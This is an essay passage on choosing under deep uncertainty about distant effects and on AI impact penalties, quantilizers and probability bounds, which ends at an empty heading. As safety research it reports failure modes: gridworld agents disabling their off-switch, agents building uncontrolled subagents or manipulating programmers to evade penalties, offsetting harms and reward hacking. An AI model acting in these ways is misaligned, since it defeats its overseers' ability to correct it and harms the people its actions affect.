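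One fault of the maximality rule is that it can permit an option that is never the best choice. Suppose your credence in some event can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Bet A pays 10 if the event happens, bet B pays 10 if it doesn't, and option C pays 4 for certain. At every credence, A or B has an expected payoff of at least 5, so C is never best. The rule still permits C, because neither bet beats it at every credence. A stricter rule requires an act to be best according to at least one probability function, which excludes C. When there are only two options, such as answering and staying silent, the two rules give nearly the same verdicts.

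### A benefit of 1 against a stake of 1,000

Suppose an answer is worth 1 to the person who receives it, and might also affect something in the distant future that is worth 1,000. If the answer raises the probability of that outcome by δ, its expected value compared with silence is

1 + 1,000δ.

Someone who has looked into the indirect effects finds reasons on both sides, and her evidence is consistent with any δ from −0.01 to +0.02. The expected value of answering then ranges from −9 to 21, so the maximality rule permits her either to answer or to stay silent. Doubling the benefit to the person would change the range to −8 to 22, and the rule would still permit both.

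Now suppose she can show that δ is at most 0.0005 in either direction. The expected value then lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so she should answer. She still doesn't know whether the answer makes the distant outcome more or less likely, but the shift is too small for its direction to affect her decision.

In general, with a near benefit B and a far stake S, answering is better as long as δ is above −B/S. Showing that the total variation distance is below B/S is enough to establish this. That threshold is one in a thousand here, and would be one in eight billion if the near benefit were one life and the stake were all eight billion people now alive. The stake is smaller if later events are likely to cancel the effect, as in Tarsney's model.

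The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that credences ought to be precise, because otherwise someone can rationally turn down a sure gain. Using the same numbers, suppose a second answer, also worth 1, shifts the distant probability by exactly as much as the first but in the opposite direction. Its value is 1 − 1,000δ, which ranges from −19 to 11. The rule permits her to withhold each answer considered alone, although giving both would bring a certain benefit of 2. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that she should compare whole plans, since giving both answers is better than giving neither according to every function in her set. Developers choose one policy to cover billions of answers, so comparing plans is the natural approach for them anyway.

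### Effects that nobody has thought of

Anyone who puts δ between −0.01 and +0.02 has presumably considered the main ways the answer could affect the future, but often nobody can identify them. Around 1930, American chemists introduced the first chlorofluorocarbons to replace refrigerator gases that poisoned people when they leaked. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first warned in 1974 that the new gases could destroy the ozone layer. This outcome had not occurred to the chemists, so they had not even judged it improbable.

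Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued in a series of essays in 2025 that such unawareness leaves people who want to do the most good for everyone without guidance. In outline, the argument has five steps:

1. An impartial altruist compares acts by all their consequences, for everyone and for all time.
2. We have not thought of many of the consequences that would matter most, and we can describe others only vaguely, as in "civilisation survives".
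3. Our evidence therefore supports only a range of expected values, not a precise one.
4. For practically any two acts, the range for the difference between them includes both gains and losses.
5. When it does, impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer either act.

DiGiovanni concludes that we should suspend judgement about which acts are better overall and choose on other grounds.

The second step is hard to deny. A critic of the third step can point to forecasters with a good record on questions they could not fully analyse, which suggests that a rough guess can be informative even when the list of possibilities is incomplete. But those questions could be settled within a few years, so the record doesn't show that anyone can estimate the total value of the future.

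People who are unaware of the details of an effect often have partial evidence about it, and that evidence need not be balanced between good and bad. In 1930 the chemists knew nothing about the danger that refrigerator gases posed to ozone, but they knew the gases were unusually stable, which made them safe in a kitchen. Stability was also a reason to expect the gases to stay in the air for a long time, and so to have lasting effects of some kind. One could object to the fourth step that effects nobody has imagined are as likely to be good as bad and so add nothing to expected value, but this is too quick because it treats unawareness as simple cluelessness.

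A better reply to the fourth step is to put an upper bound on how much an act can change by any route. If the known effects of an answer shift the probability of a distant outcome by at most 0.0005, but unimagined ones might add another 0.0015 in either direction, the range in the example widens to between −1 and 3 and there is no longer a verdict. If physical laws meant that all routes together contribute at most 0.0005, the verdict would stand without anyone having to list the routes. Mixing may provide something close to such a bound for a delayed bus, though nobody has proved it, but it provides none for a new chemical or a new theorem.

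Other critics dispute the fifth step. They argue that the visible good of saving a child is a reason to do it, and that vague worries about the rest of time can't cancel that reason unless they support a different conclusion. A defender of DiGiovanni can answer that he claims only that the worries leave the overall comparison open, not that they count against saving the child. In 2025 Sylvester Kollin and colleagues, including DiGiovanni, developed a compromise called bracketing, which lets people set aside the effects they are clueless about and decide based on the rest.

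If we ignore the effects we are clueless about, our verdict can depend on how we group effects, much as the principle of indifference depends on how we divide up possibilities. Suppose an answer brings a near benefit of 1 and also moves some resource from one distant region to another. The move changes welfare in the first region by an unknown amount x, which may be positive or negative, and in the second by −x − 2. If we consider the regions separately, we are clueless about each and ignore both, which leaves a gain of 1. If we consider them together, x cancels out, leaving a loss of 2, so the answer does a net harm of 1.

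The argument may also prove too much. Greaves observes that the conditions for complex cluelessness hold for ordinary decisions, such as choosing a career, having children or giving up caffeine. Few people feel paralysed by these decisions, and we would regard someone who did as unwell. This may show that the unease about charity is misplaced, or only that people don't try to weigh the whole future in everyday life.

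Developers don't have to settle whether unforeseeable effects can be ignored if their specification only limits drug reactions over the next month, since far fewer unimagined effects can reach its variables in that time. But if they claim that an output is safe for the world as a whole, unawareness directly undermines the claim, because their world model leaves out any effect nobody has thought of. The distant effects of silence are just as unknown as those of answering, so someone who is clueless about how the two compare has no more reason to prefer that the assistant stay silent than that it answer.

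### Timing, wording and content

The answer about the antibiotic affects the world through its timing, its wording and what it tells the woman. Timing is the clearest case of simple cluelessness. Her twelve minutes change which bus she catches and perhaps who is born, but these effects are so sensitive to small details that any story in which they do harm has a matching story in which they do good. This would no longer hold if a system observed the crossing and timed its answer to produce a particular effect. Nor would it hold if an assistant saved billions of people a wait on the telephone, because they would predictably have more free time, even though nobody could trace the separate delays.

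Many choices of wording can be treated like choices of timing. "Yes" and "yes, with food" take different amounts of time to read, and the choice between them affects the distant future mostly through that difference. A model's preference for particular words does shift the odds of what people write and say, as happened with "delve". That preference still meets Friederich's looser condition for simple cluelessness, because nobody has a reason to think that a world where people use "delve" more often is substantially better or worse.

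We can't assume that the effects of tone cancel out. If the assistant words its medical advice more cautiously, more people will see a doctor. Some of them will learn early that they are ill, others will take appointments from patients who need them more, and many people may learn to skip warnings. These effects aren't symmetric, and they recur because the assistant uses the same tone in every conversation.

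Complex cluelessness is most common for the effects of an output's content, but some effects that a world model omits are foreseeable. The woman's brother takes a different drug, and it is quite predictable that some people will pass advice on to relatives for whom it is wrong. Developers cannot use a principle of indifference to justify ignoring that. They can estimate how often it happens and add a sentence about it to the answer.

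For other content, we can foresee the kinds of effects it might have but not whether they would be good or bad overall. Friederich gives the example of research into reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. It might provide a way to limit warming, but it might also make governments less willing to cut emissions, and reflecting sunlight would change rainfall too. Even a small trial could weaken the resolve to cut emissions, so it is hard to learn the overall effect by experiment. An assistant that helps with such research contributes to all of these effects. Friederich thinks most efforts to reduce risks to humanity's survival have similarly unclear overall effects, and that merely drawing attention to a neglected danger can give malevolent people ideas. An assistant that refuses to discuss such dangers avoids that risk but withholds help from people trying to prevent them.

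Accurate personal advice is less dramatic but far more common. It helps the person who asks, but in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues it also gives her less reason to study, which slowly reduces what everyone knows. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger over several decades, but part of the question can be tested, unlike the long-run effects of a late bus. Researchers could randomly give some patients access to an assistant and test a year later how well each group understood its own medicines.

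## Penalising an AI for its predicted impact

If developers can't list everything an assistant might affect, they could instead add an impact penalty to its objective, a term that lowers its score for changing the world relative to a baseline. This general penalty is meant to cover even damage that nobody thought to forbid. For example, a very powerful AI could filter the spam from an email account by shutting down the internet, but this would change so much else that the penalty should outweigh the gain.

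### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's objective as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R measures the impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They give u an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble, so that it can't make up for an enormous impact by doing the task enormously well.

The AI is switched on by a signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. To calculate R, the AI predicts the future given that the signal got through, and then predicts it given that the gas blocked the signal. The AI sits in a sealed box, because otherwise the two futures would differ as soon as people saw that it was on.

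R compares the two predictions for each cell of worlds that agree on the designers' millions or billions of chosen quantities, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io:

R = max |P(cell | on) − P(cell | off)|, over all cells.

R depends only on the AI's predictions, so nobody has to measure these quantities. The designers have to leave out any quantity too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI couldn't seize power without disturbing many of the other quantities.

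But because this R measures only one cell at a time, it could miss even that. If an AI took control of 900 of 1,000 high-or-low variables and left the other 100 random, no cell's probability would change by more than about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the penalty would be almost zero. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of their maximum might work, and this example suggests that designers would need one.

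The designers also have to choose μ. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose a careful plan has u = 0.4 and R = 0.3, a drastic plan has u = 1 and R = 0.5, and doing nothing scores 0. Above μ = 2, the AI does nothing. Just below 2, the drastic plan scores slightly more than 0, while the careful plan still scores about −0.2. No value of μ makes the AI choose the careful plan.

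Some tasks may have no low-impact solution, since people may talk about whatever the AI does. One solution is to exempt the content of the AI's message from the penalty. The AI then compares the world in which it sent the message with one in which a random generator sent the same message by chance. The penalty still discourages the AI from copying itself onto other computers, but it doesn't limit the message's effects. This exempts nearly all of the medical assistant's influence.

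Another version exempts only the AI's success at its task from the penalty. Suppose the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random device picks one if the AI is off. The AI compares only the futures in which the chosen stock beats all the others. It may make that outcome much more likely than one in a thousand, but everything else should look as it would if the random device had happened to pick the best stock.

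### Subtract first or average first

The AI is not penalised for serving the apricot breakfast that won Alice the election if it gave her a 50% chance of winning whatever it served, because its two predictions were then the same. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that the AI's limitations help here, since the harder an outcome is to predict, the closer the two probabilities tend to be. An AI that could predict that apricots would make Alice win would be penalised, because its two predictions would differ greatly.

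This works only if the AI estimates the probability of an outcome with itself on and with itself off, then subtracts, as Armstrong specified in 2012. Suppose a hurricane will strike either Florida or Texas, with equal chances if the AI is off. If the AI is on, an idle remark it makes disturbs the air enough to make the hurricane's path independent of the path it would otherwise have taken. The chance that the hurricane strikes Florida is still 50%, so subtracting the probabilities gives a penalty of 0. But if the AI estimates the difference between the two worlds directly, it finds a 50% chance that the hurricane strikes a different state, and the penalty is 1/2.

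Now let the AI influence the path, so that the hurricane strikes Florida with probability p when the AI is on. Subtracting gives |p − 1/2|. If the two paths are still independent, the direct estimate is

p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever p is.

| What the AI does | Chance of Florida | Subtracting the probabilities | Estimating the difference directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an idle remark | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
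| Pushes the hurricane slightly towards Texas | 40% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Sends it to Texas for certain | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The direct estimate penalises the AI as much for an idle remark as for aiming a hurricane at Texas, so it does not discourage the AI from aiming one.

It is easy to make the mistake of measuring the distance between the two worlds before averaging instead of after. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) argue that a penalty should cover only predictable effects, because lifting a finger can change who is born. But their example formula for the method that uses billions of variables averages the distance between the two worlds, which counts unpredictable effects in full. The general penalty that Arbital criticises also averages a distance, and several of Arbital's objections depend on its doing so.

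### Importance and detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein intend their measure based on utility functions to show how much it matters to know that the AI is on. The AI calculates it given other facts about the world, so the result depends on which facts the designers include. If the AI's being on is one of the million yes-or-no events in Christiano's hurricane example, knowing it barely helps someone predict the hurricane unless they also know all the other events, in which case they can predict it with certainty. The penalty would therefore include butterfly effects again if the listed facts described the air in enough detail.

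The designers must also choose the utility functions and leave out any that depend directly on whether the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence might select a set that covers whatever people may care about. That would require trusting an AI with much of the problem the penalty was supposed to solve.

Armstrong and Levinstein's other idea is that an AI has had little impact if nobody can later tell that it was ever on. Similarly, if no trace remains of someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably made very little difference. The AI estimates whether an ideal reasoner with all the evidence available in, say, fifty years could tell whether it had been on. But such a reasoner might always be able to tell, however careful the AI was. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore give the reasoner a randomly chosen share of the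 evidence, and find the smallest share at which the evidence is more than ten times as likely under one possibility, that the AI was on or that it was never on, as under the other.

This share, R, is small when the AI is conspicuous, so subtracting μR would reward the AI for leaving traces everywhere. The formula needs something like 1 − R instead. A larger problem is that how easily someone can detect a change has little to do with how much it matters. If an AI printed a tiny serial number on every grain of rice, the numbers would be very easy to detect, whereas a few hundred extra deaths from a common illness might never be noticed.

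### Five objections

Suppose designers define impact as the number of things an action affects. Every action then has the maximum impact, since even a twitch of the thumb slightly moves atoms on the other side of the galaxy. A penalty that is the same for every action can't affect the AI's choice. Arbital warns that this could go unnoticed during training. A weak AI might be aware of only a few effects of each action and try to keep them small. Once it learned enough physics to see that everything it did affected everything else, the penalty would stop restraining it. Measuring impact by changes in probability avoids this, because a twitch hardly changes the odds of anything in another galaxy.

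The second objection is that a penalty may already be at its maximum inside a chaotic system such as the weather, so the AI can do what it likes there without increasing it. The hurricane table shows why this happens and how subtracting probabilities prevents it. But if unpredictable effects are not penalised, an AI might try to use them. *Overcoming clinginess in impact measures* includes this objection to a scheme that permits only listed kinds of change, since the agent would have an incentive to act through butterfly effects that are hard to model. However, the AI has to predict such effects to bring about a particular outcome with them, and a penalty based on the same predictions would then include them. The loophole remains if the penalty uses a cruder world model than the AI's planning does, or if training has taught the AI a useful habit whose effects its world model can't predict.

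The third objection is that a penalty can encourage an AI to offset the good it does. An AI that cures cancer lowers the death rate, and it could reduce its penalty by killing enough people to bring the rate back up. Subtracting probabilities doesn't help, since the fall in deaths is predictable. The designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but according to Arbital this exempts too much. If the task is to paint cars pink, the AI might use paint made of tiny machines that go on copying themselves. Distinguishing the harmless consequences of success from the harmful ones seems to require knowing what people value, which designers hoped to avoid by using a general penalty. Some offsetting is also desirable. As Naiff and Goel note, a robot that opens the front door to fetch the groceries should close it again.

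A penalty could also reward an AI for keeping the world on the path it would otherwise have followed. Arbital's examples are an AI that spreads across galaxies to do this and one that builds a weather-control system so that its later actions won't disturb the weather. If the penalty subtracts probabilities, the AI gains nothing by cancelling accidental disturbances, and the weather-control system would itself be a large, predictable change. But people's reactions are often predictable, so an AI might still manipulate its programmers into behaving as they would have if it had done nothing.

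The last objection is that unforeseeable harm is still harm. Arbital asks whether an AI may release poison into the environment as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. Suppose the poison will kill 100 people in a city of ten million, where about 1,900 people die in an ordinary week, give or take 44. Each resident's risk rises by only one in 100,000, but the chance that more than 1,950 people die that week rises from about 13% to 87%, so a penalty that includes the number of deaths would be large. Given the same weekly variation, a poison that killed one person would change the probability of exceeding any given death toll by less than one percentage point, so the penalty would be small unless the designers gave deaths a great deal of weight.

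That reply depends on the AI knowing that the substance is poisonous. If the AI has never considered the possibility, the penalty is zero, as it would have been for the first chlorofluorocarbons. The AI also has a reason not to find out. Naiff and Goel point out that a penalty based on the AI's own world model gives it an incentive to change that model until its plans look harmless.

Giving every change the same weight doesn't solve the problem either. Naiff and Goel describe an argument by Armstrong in which an AI's actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced, and the AI predicts that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the amount of matter displaced, killing everyone is trivial by comparison. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers must still ask what people care about, but they think people may agree more on what is important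 than on what is good, since Gandhi and Hitler, for example, would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event.

### Options instead of outcomes

Two later penalties measure what the agent could still do after it acts. In 2018 a team at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, which measures how much harder it has become to reach other states of the world. For two states x and y, let N be the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. With γ slightly below 1, the reachability of y from x is

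r(x, y) = the largest average of γᴺ that any strategy achieves.

It is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. If s is the state after the agent's action and b is the baseline state, the penalty is

the average over all states y of max(r(b, y) − r(s, y), 0).

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) wanted to fix a fault in simpler penalties. Those penalties depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, so they were the same whether it broke one vase or a hundred.

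Their measure penalises breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but not much more if every combination of whole and broken vases counts as a separate state. With γ set to 1, breaking the first vase makes half of those states permanently unreachable, and breaking the second removes half of the rest. The total penalty after k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The penalty for breaking ten vases is already above 0.999, so breaking the other ninety would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which might help.

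The baseline matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several combinations of the two in gridworlds, simulated boards where an agent moves one square at a time. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it would have been irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, it rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to break, as it would have in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems. But doing nothing is not always a sensible baseline. A self-driving car that did nothing on a winding road would crash and spill any coffee on board, so it would not be penalised for spilling the coffee while driving.

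The other approach is called attainable utility preservation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward for goal i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. Later rewards count for slightly less. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

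R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅).

Here R is the reward for the task, unlike Armstrong and Levinstein's R, and λ plays the role of μ. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, partly because an agent facing shutdown could greatly increase what it can achieve by disabling its off-switch.

Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random and tested the agent in five gridworlds. The table shows whether each agent avoided the side effect.

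| Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | no | yes | yes |
| Bumping into a person | no | yes | yes |
| Disabling the off-switch | no | no | yes |
| Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | yes | no | yes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | yes | yes | yes |

Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would also have passed every test if it had used their baseline and counted gains. Five random goals were enough to prevent side effects in the crate test, which suggests actions that damage one goal often damage many others.

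The successful agent had a perfect model of each board and looked nine steps ahead. A simpler version that compared only the next step disabled its off-switch. For the goal of staying switched on, with each step worth 0.996 times the one before, disabling the switch now gives a value of 250. Waiting gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on its next move. The simpler version therefore calculated a difference of 1, when the real difference was 250. Looking further ahead solves this on a small board, but nobody can simulate a hundred years of consequences for every answer about antibiotics.

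None of these tests involved a chaotic system. In principle, attainable utility should handle accidental effects well, because each Q is an average and the penalty is the difference between two of these averages. Suppose one of the extra goals is for it to rain in Leeds next month. An answer that accidentally changes the weather leaves the agent's chance of getting rain the same, so it incurs no penalty. But an action that gave the agent control over the weather would make the goal much easier to achieve, so it would incur a large penalty.

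Relative reachability does worse if each state describes the world exactly. In a chaotic world, acting and doing nothing soon lead to almost completely different sets of exact states, so every action again gets about the same maxed-out penalty. The remedy is again to use coarser states, such as wet and dry.

Both measures concern the agent's own abilities, which may have little connection to what happens to other people. If the woman's brother follows advice that is wrong for his drug, the assistant can still pursue most random goals as well as before. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* sets out a related objection by Armstrong. An agent penalised for gaining power can build a second agent that it doesn't control, and let that one gain the power. According to Naiff and Goel, this gets around penalties for gaining abilities but not penalties for losing them. They add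 that the agent could persuade a person to act for it, which would be the natural method for a system that only produces text.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Computing either penalty requires knowing the state of the world, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this confines them to simple settings such as gridworlds. Later work has kept parts of the approach. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), an agent imagines the value of acting and of doing nothing, and is penalised only for changes for the worse. That leaves it free to do good, but in gridworld tests by Turner and colleagues, the version of their agent that was penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch.

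*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts λ while the system is running. The adjustment uses conformal methods, which use a record of past errors to keep future errors near a chosen rate. This guarantees how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run, meaning over many decisions rather than far into the future. The system can adjust only after someone observes an undesirable outcome, so harm that appears decades later comes too late to change λ.

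Experiments with language-model agents have mostly penalised particular harms. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do one another favours, some of which risked damaging the work of an absent team. Penalising this damage reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of requests that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier actions seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours instead of refusing them.

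*RLVP* (2026) penalises specific actions that a program can verify, and pairs each penalty with credit for the safe alternative. Agents trained this way took a sixth as many destructive actions as agents trained only on results. They also issued more productive commands, so they didn't become safer simply by doing less, which is a common worry about impact penalties.

These methods work on realistic tasks because their designers decide in advance which effects count, so the methods lose the main attraction of a general penalty, which is that it covers effects nobody thought of. A developer could penalise an assistant for giving advice that is dangerous to relatives who take other drugs, but only if the developer had thought of a case like the woman's brother.

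## Bounds that do not depend on the omitted variables

Developers can't list everything an answer might affect, but they can calculate the probability of each possible answer, because a language model produces those probabilities as it writes. If a system affects the world only through its answers, two systems that give the same answers with nearly the same probabilities must make any later outcome nearly equally likely.

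### The same world, different replies

Let p(m) be the probability that the assistant gives reply m to a certain question. Let q(m) be the probability of the same reply under the baseline, which could be a typical pharmacist typing into the same window. Pick any later event A, such as rain in Leeds on 1 March 2080, and let w(m) be its probability after reply m. Nobody knows w(m), but it is the same number whoever wrote the reply. The overall probability of A is the average of w(m) over the possible replies, so the assistant and the pharmacist make it differ by

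P(A) − Q(A) = Σ [p(m) − q(m)] × w(m).

Since w(m) lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when w(m) is 1 for every reply that the assistant gives more often than the pharmacist and 0 for every other reply. The sum is then the total extra probability of the replies that the assistant favours, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions of replies. Therefore

TV(futures) ≤ TV(replies).

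Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It is also why applying the doubling map to two distributions could never move them further apart, though here the rule is how the entire world evolves. If the pharmacist would answer yes 97% of the time and the assistant answers yes 99% of the time, the distance between their replies is 0.02. We then know, without having to describe the weather, the bus or the brother, that the probability of rain, of an election result or of an illness in the woman's family differs by at most two percentage points between the two cases, whether tomorrow or in a thousand years.

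The bound also covers outputs chosen for their distant effects, as long as developers compare the replies separately for each observation the system could make. Suppose the system that reads the 21st binary digit of x, and nudges x only when the digit is 1 so that x always ends up below one half, is compared with a baseline that tosses a coin to decide whether to nudge. Both nudge half the time, so a developer who compared only overall frequencies would find no difference. But when the digit is 1, the first system always nudges and the baseline nudges half the time, so the distance between them is 1/2. The distance is also 1/2 when the digit is 0. This equals the true effect, because reading the digit raises the chance that x ends up below one half from 1/2 to 1.

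The bound is too loose to be useful for most real replies. If the assistant always gives the same reply m, the distance is 1 − q(m), which is only 0.03 when the reply is a bare "yes". But if the reply is sixty words long and a pharmacist would typically choose each word with a probability of one in four, the probability of that exact wording is about 10⁻³⁶. The distance is then practically 1, so the bound allows any outcome, even if the reply is as harmless as the pharmacist's own.

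Developers could shrink the distance by counting all wordings with the same meaning as one reply, but they would have to assume that the wording doesn't change the odds of anything they care about. The bound was meant to avoid such claims about the world. This assumption is plausible for "yes" and "yes, with food", but not for a cautious tone and a confident one.

### Limiting how much likelier a reply can become

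Another kind of bound limits ratios instead of differences. Suppose the assistant is never more than c times as likely as the baseline to give any particular reply, so that p(m) ≤ c × q(m) for every m. Let h(m) be the expected harm that follows reply m, anywhere and at any time. Provided that h(m) is never negative,

Σ p(m)h(m) ≤ c × Σ q(m)h(m).

Expected harm is therefore at most c times its value under the baseline. This holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of, because the argument never uses the values of h(m).

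Jessica Taylor built a type of agent around this bound while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her "quantilizer" starts from a baseline distribution of actions, such as the replies people would give, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top 1%, or whatever share the designers choose. Carey (2019) gives a short proof that the ratio bound applies in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The replies in the top 1% have a total probability of 0.01 under the baseline, which the quantilizer scales up to 1. Each becomes at most 100 times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible, so c = 100.

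If an average human reply has an expected harm of 10⁻⁹, a reply drawn at random from the top-scoring 1% has an expected harm of at most 10⁻⁷. Over a billion replies, that is up to 100 expected harms, compared with 1 from a billion human replies. The total reaches 100 only if every harmful reply is in the top 1%. This could happen, because a scoring rule that omits a harm may give high scores to the replies that cause it. If harm were unrelated to the score, the expected total would be 1, the same as for human replies.

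Taylor also proved that no other method does better under the same guarantee. In the worst case, all the harm follows from the reply whose probability rose by the largest factor, so only the largest ratio matters. Under a cap of 100, designers gain most by making the best-scoring replies 100 times as likely as in the baseline and dropping the rest. If an agent does something that the baseline would never do, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

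A simple way to stay under the cap is to draw 100 replies from the baseline and send the best one. Reply m can be sent only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 × q(m). This bound rises with the number of draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that drawing too many replies leads to reward hacking, in which replies score well without being good, and offers a more pessimistic selection method that doesn't get worse with more draws.

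The guarantee depends on counting harms separately from benefits. Carey shows that it fails if the effects missing from the score can be good as well as bad, without limit. Suppose half of all human replies have a hidden effect of +1,000 and half have one of −1,000. The average is 0, so a limit of 100 times the average is also 0, but the top 1% could consist entirely of replies with the bad effect. h(m) should also exclude harm that would have happened anyway. If it included every road death in Britain next year, about 1,600, the limit would be 100 times that, or 160,000 deaths. It is more useful to define h(m) as the amount by which a reply raises expected harm above its level after silence, or zero if the reply lowers it. This is a difference between two averages, so accidental butterfly effects mostly cancel out.

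In Carey's experiments, quantilizers learned from human play in three simulated environments, each with a score that only roughly matched what the designer wanted. In video pinball, for example, an agent can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. In all three environments, the quantilizers beat agents trained only to maximise the rough score. A quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of people in only one, and quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which Taylor's guarantee applied.

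Limits on ratios and limits on total variation distance protect against different dangers. The distance between the quantilizer's replies and ordinary human replies is 0.99, so the data-processing bound rules out almost nothing, yet a one-in-a-billion harm can't become likelier than one in ten million. Another assistant might copy the pharmacist except in one conversation in a thousand, when it says something dangerous that no pharmacist would say. Its distance is only 0.001, but its ratio is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, proved that an agent would use a limit on distance in much this way. If it maximises its objective under such a limit, only the actions its objective ranks highest become more likely, even when the baseline is perfectly trustworthy.

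### Short answers and private data

A system that can send only k bits has 2ᵏ possible outputs. A random generator would send each with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and no probability can exceed 1, so the system is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the generator to send any given output. Its expected harm is therefore at most 2ᵏ times that of a random answer, however intelligent or hostile the system is. Even if the AI in Yudkowsky's story could foresee every hurricane and answer as it liked, its yes or no could at most double the chance of a hurricane compared with a coin toss.

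The factor is about a million at 20 bits. The sixty-word reply, with the equivalent of four options for each word, carries 120 bits, for a factor of about 10³⁶. The quantilizer's factor of 100 corresponds to between six and seven bits.

The limit is useful only if a random answer would be acceptable, which it would not be when deciding whether two drugs are safe together. The designers also have to count every choice the system makes, including when it answers. A system that can send its yes or no at any millisecond within a second has 1,000 moments to choose from, which adds about ten bits and multiplies the limit by 1,000.

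Differential privacy applies a ratio bound to data about people. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. Most such algorithms add random noise to meet this bound. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an insurer uses the published statistics to set premiums. The chance that a woman's premium goes up is then at most about 1.105 times what it would have been if she had left her record out. Like the data-processing bound, this guarantee holds after any later processing, because the insurer reacts only to the published numbers.

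Developers could limit how much one output influences later models by training them with ε-differential privacy for each document. A single posted answer could then change the probability of anything a later model does by at most a factor of e^ε. For a thousand answers from the same assistant, however, the factor is e^(1,000ε). With ε at 0.1 that is about 10⁴³, so the guarantee offers no useful protection against a habit repeated across thousands of documents.

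### When harm depends on many outputs together

The figure of 100 expected harms from a billion replies came from adding up the harms each reply does by itself, but some harms arise only from a combination of replies. Suppose each of 30 replies can lean towards a left-wing or a right-wing party, and human authors lean each way half the time. A quantilizer that keeps the top half, using a score that slightly favours the left, leans left every time. Its c is only 2 for each reply, but human authors would lean left in all 30 replies with a probability of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, while the quantilizer always does.

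In general, the ratio for N replies together can reach cᴺ. A bias shared across replies can cause this, and MIRI notes that Taylor's ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To keep the combined factor at 100 over a million replies, designers would have to cap each reply's factor at about 1.0000046, which leaves almost no room to improve on human replies.

They could instead select only once. If they drew 100 complete assistants at random from a process they trusted and released the best, c would be 100 for everything the assistant ever did, including harms that depend on all its replies together. But they would need to know that a typical assistant from this process does acceptably little harm over its whole life, which is much harder to judge than the harm of one pharmacist's reply.

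Distances accumulate more slowly than ratios. If each reply is within a distance d of the baseline, whatever came before it, N replies together are within Nd. A billion replies at one in a million each would give 1,000, which is no bound at all. A better result comes from Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio:

D = Σ p(m) ln[p(m)/q(m)].

Divergences also add up over successive replies, and the total variation distance is at most √(D/2), where D is the divergence. If each reply has a divergence of 2 × 10⁻¹², its distance is at most one in a million. After a billion replies, the total divergence is 0.002, so the distance is at most about 0.03.

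But a small divergence gives weak protection against rare disasters, because it limits only an average. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion under the baseline. If no output's ratio exceeds e, the event's probability stays below three in a billion. Limiting the divergence to 1 also limits the ratio to e, but only on average, so the event's probability could rise to about 6%.

### Staying close to a trusted model

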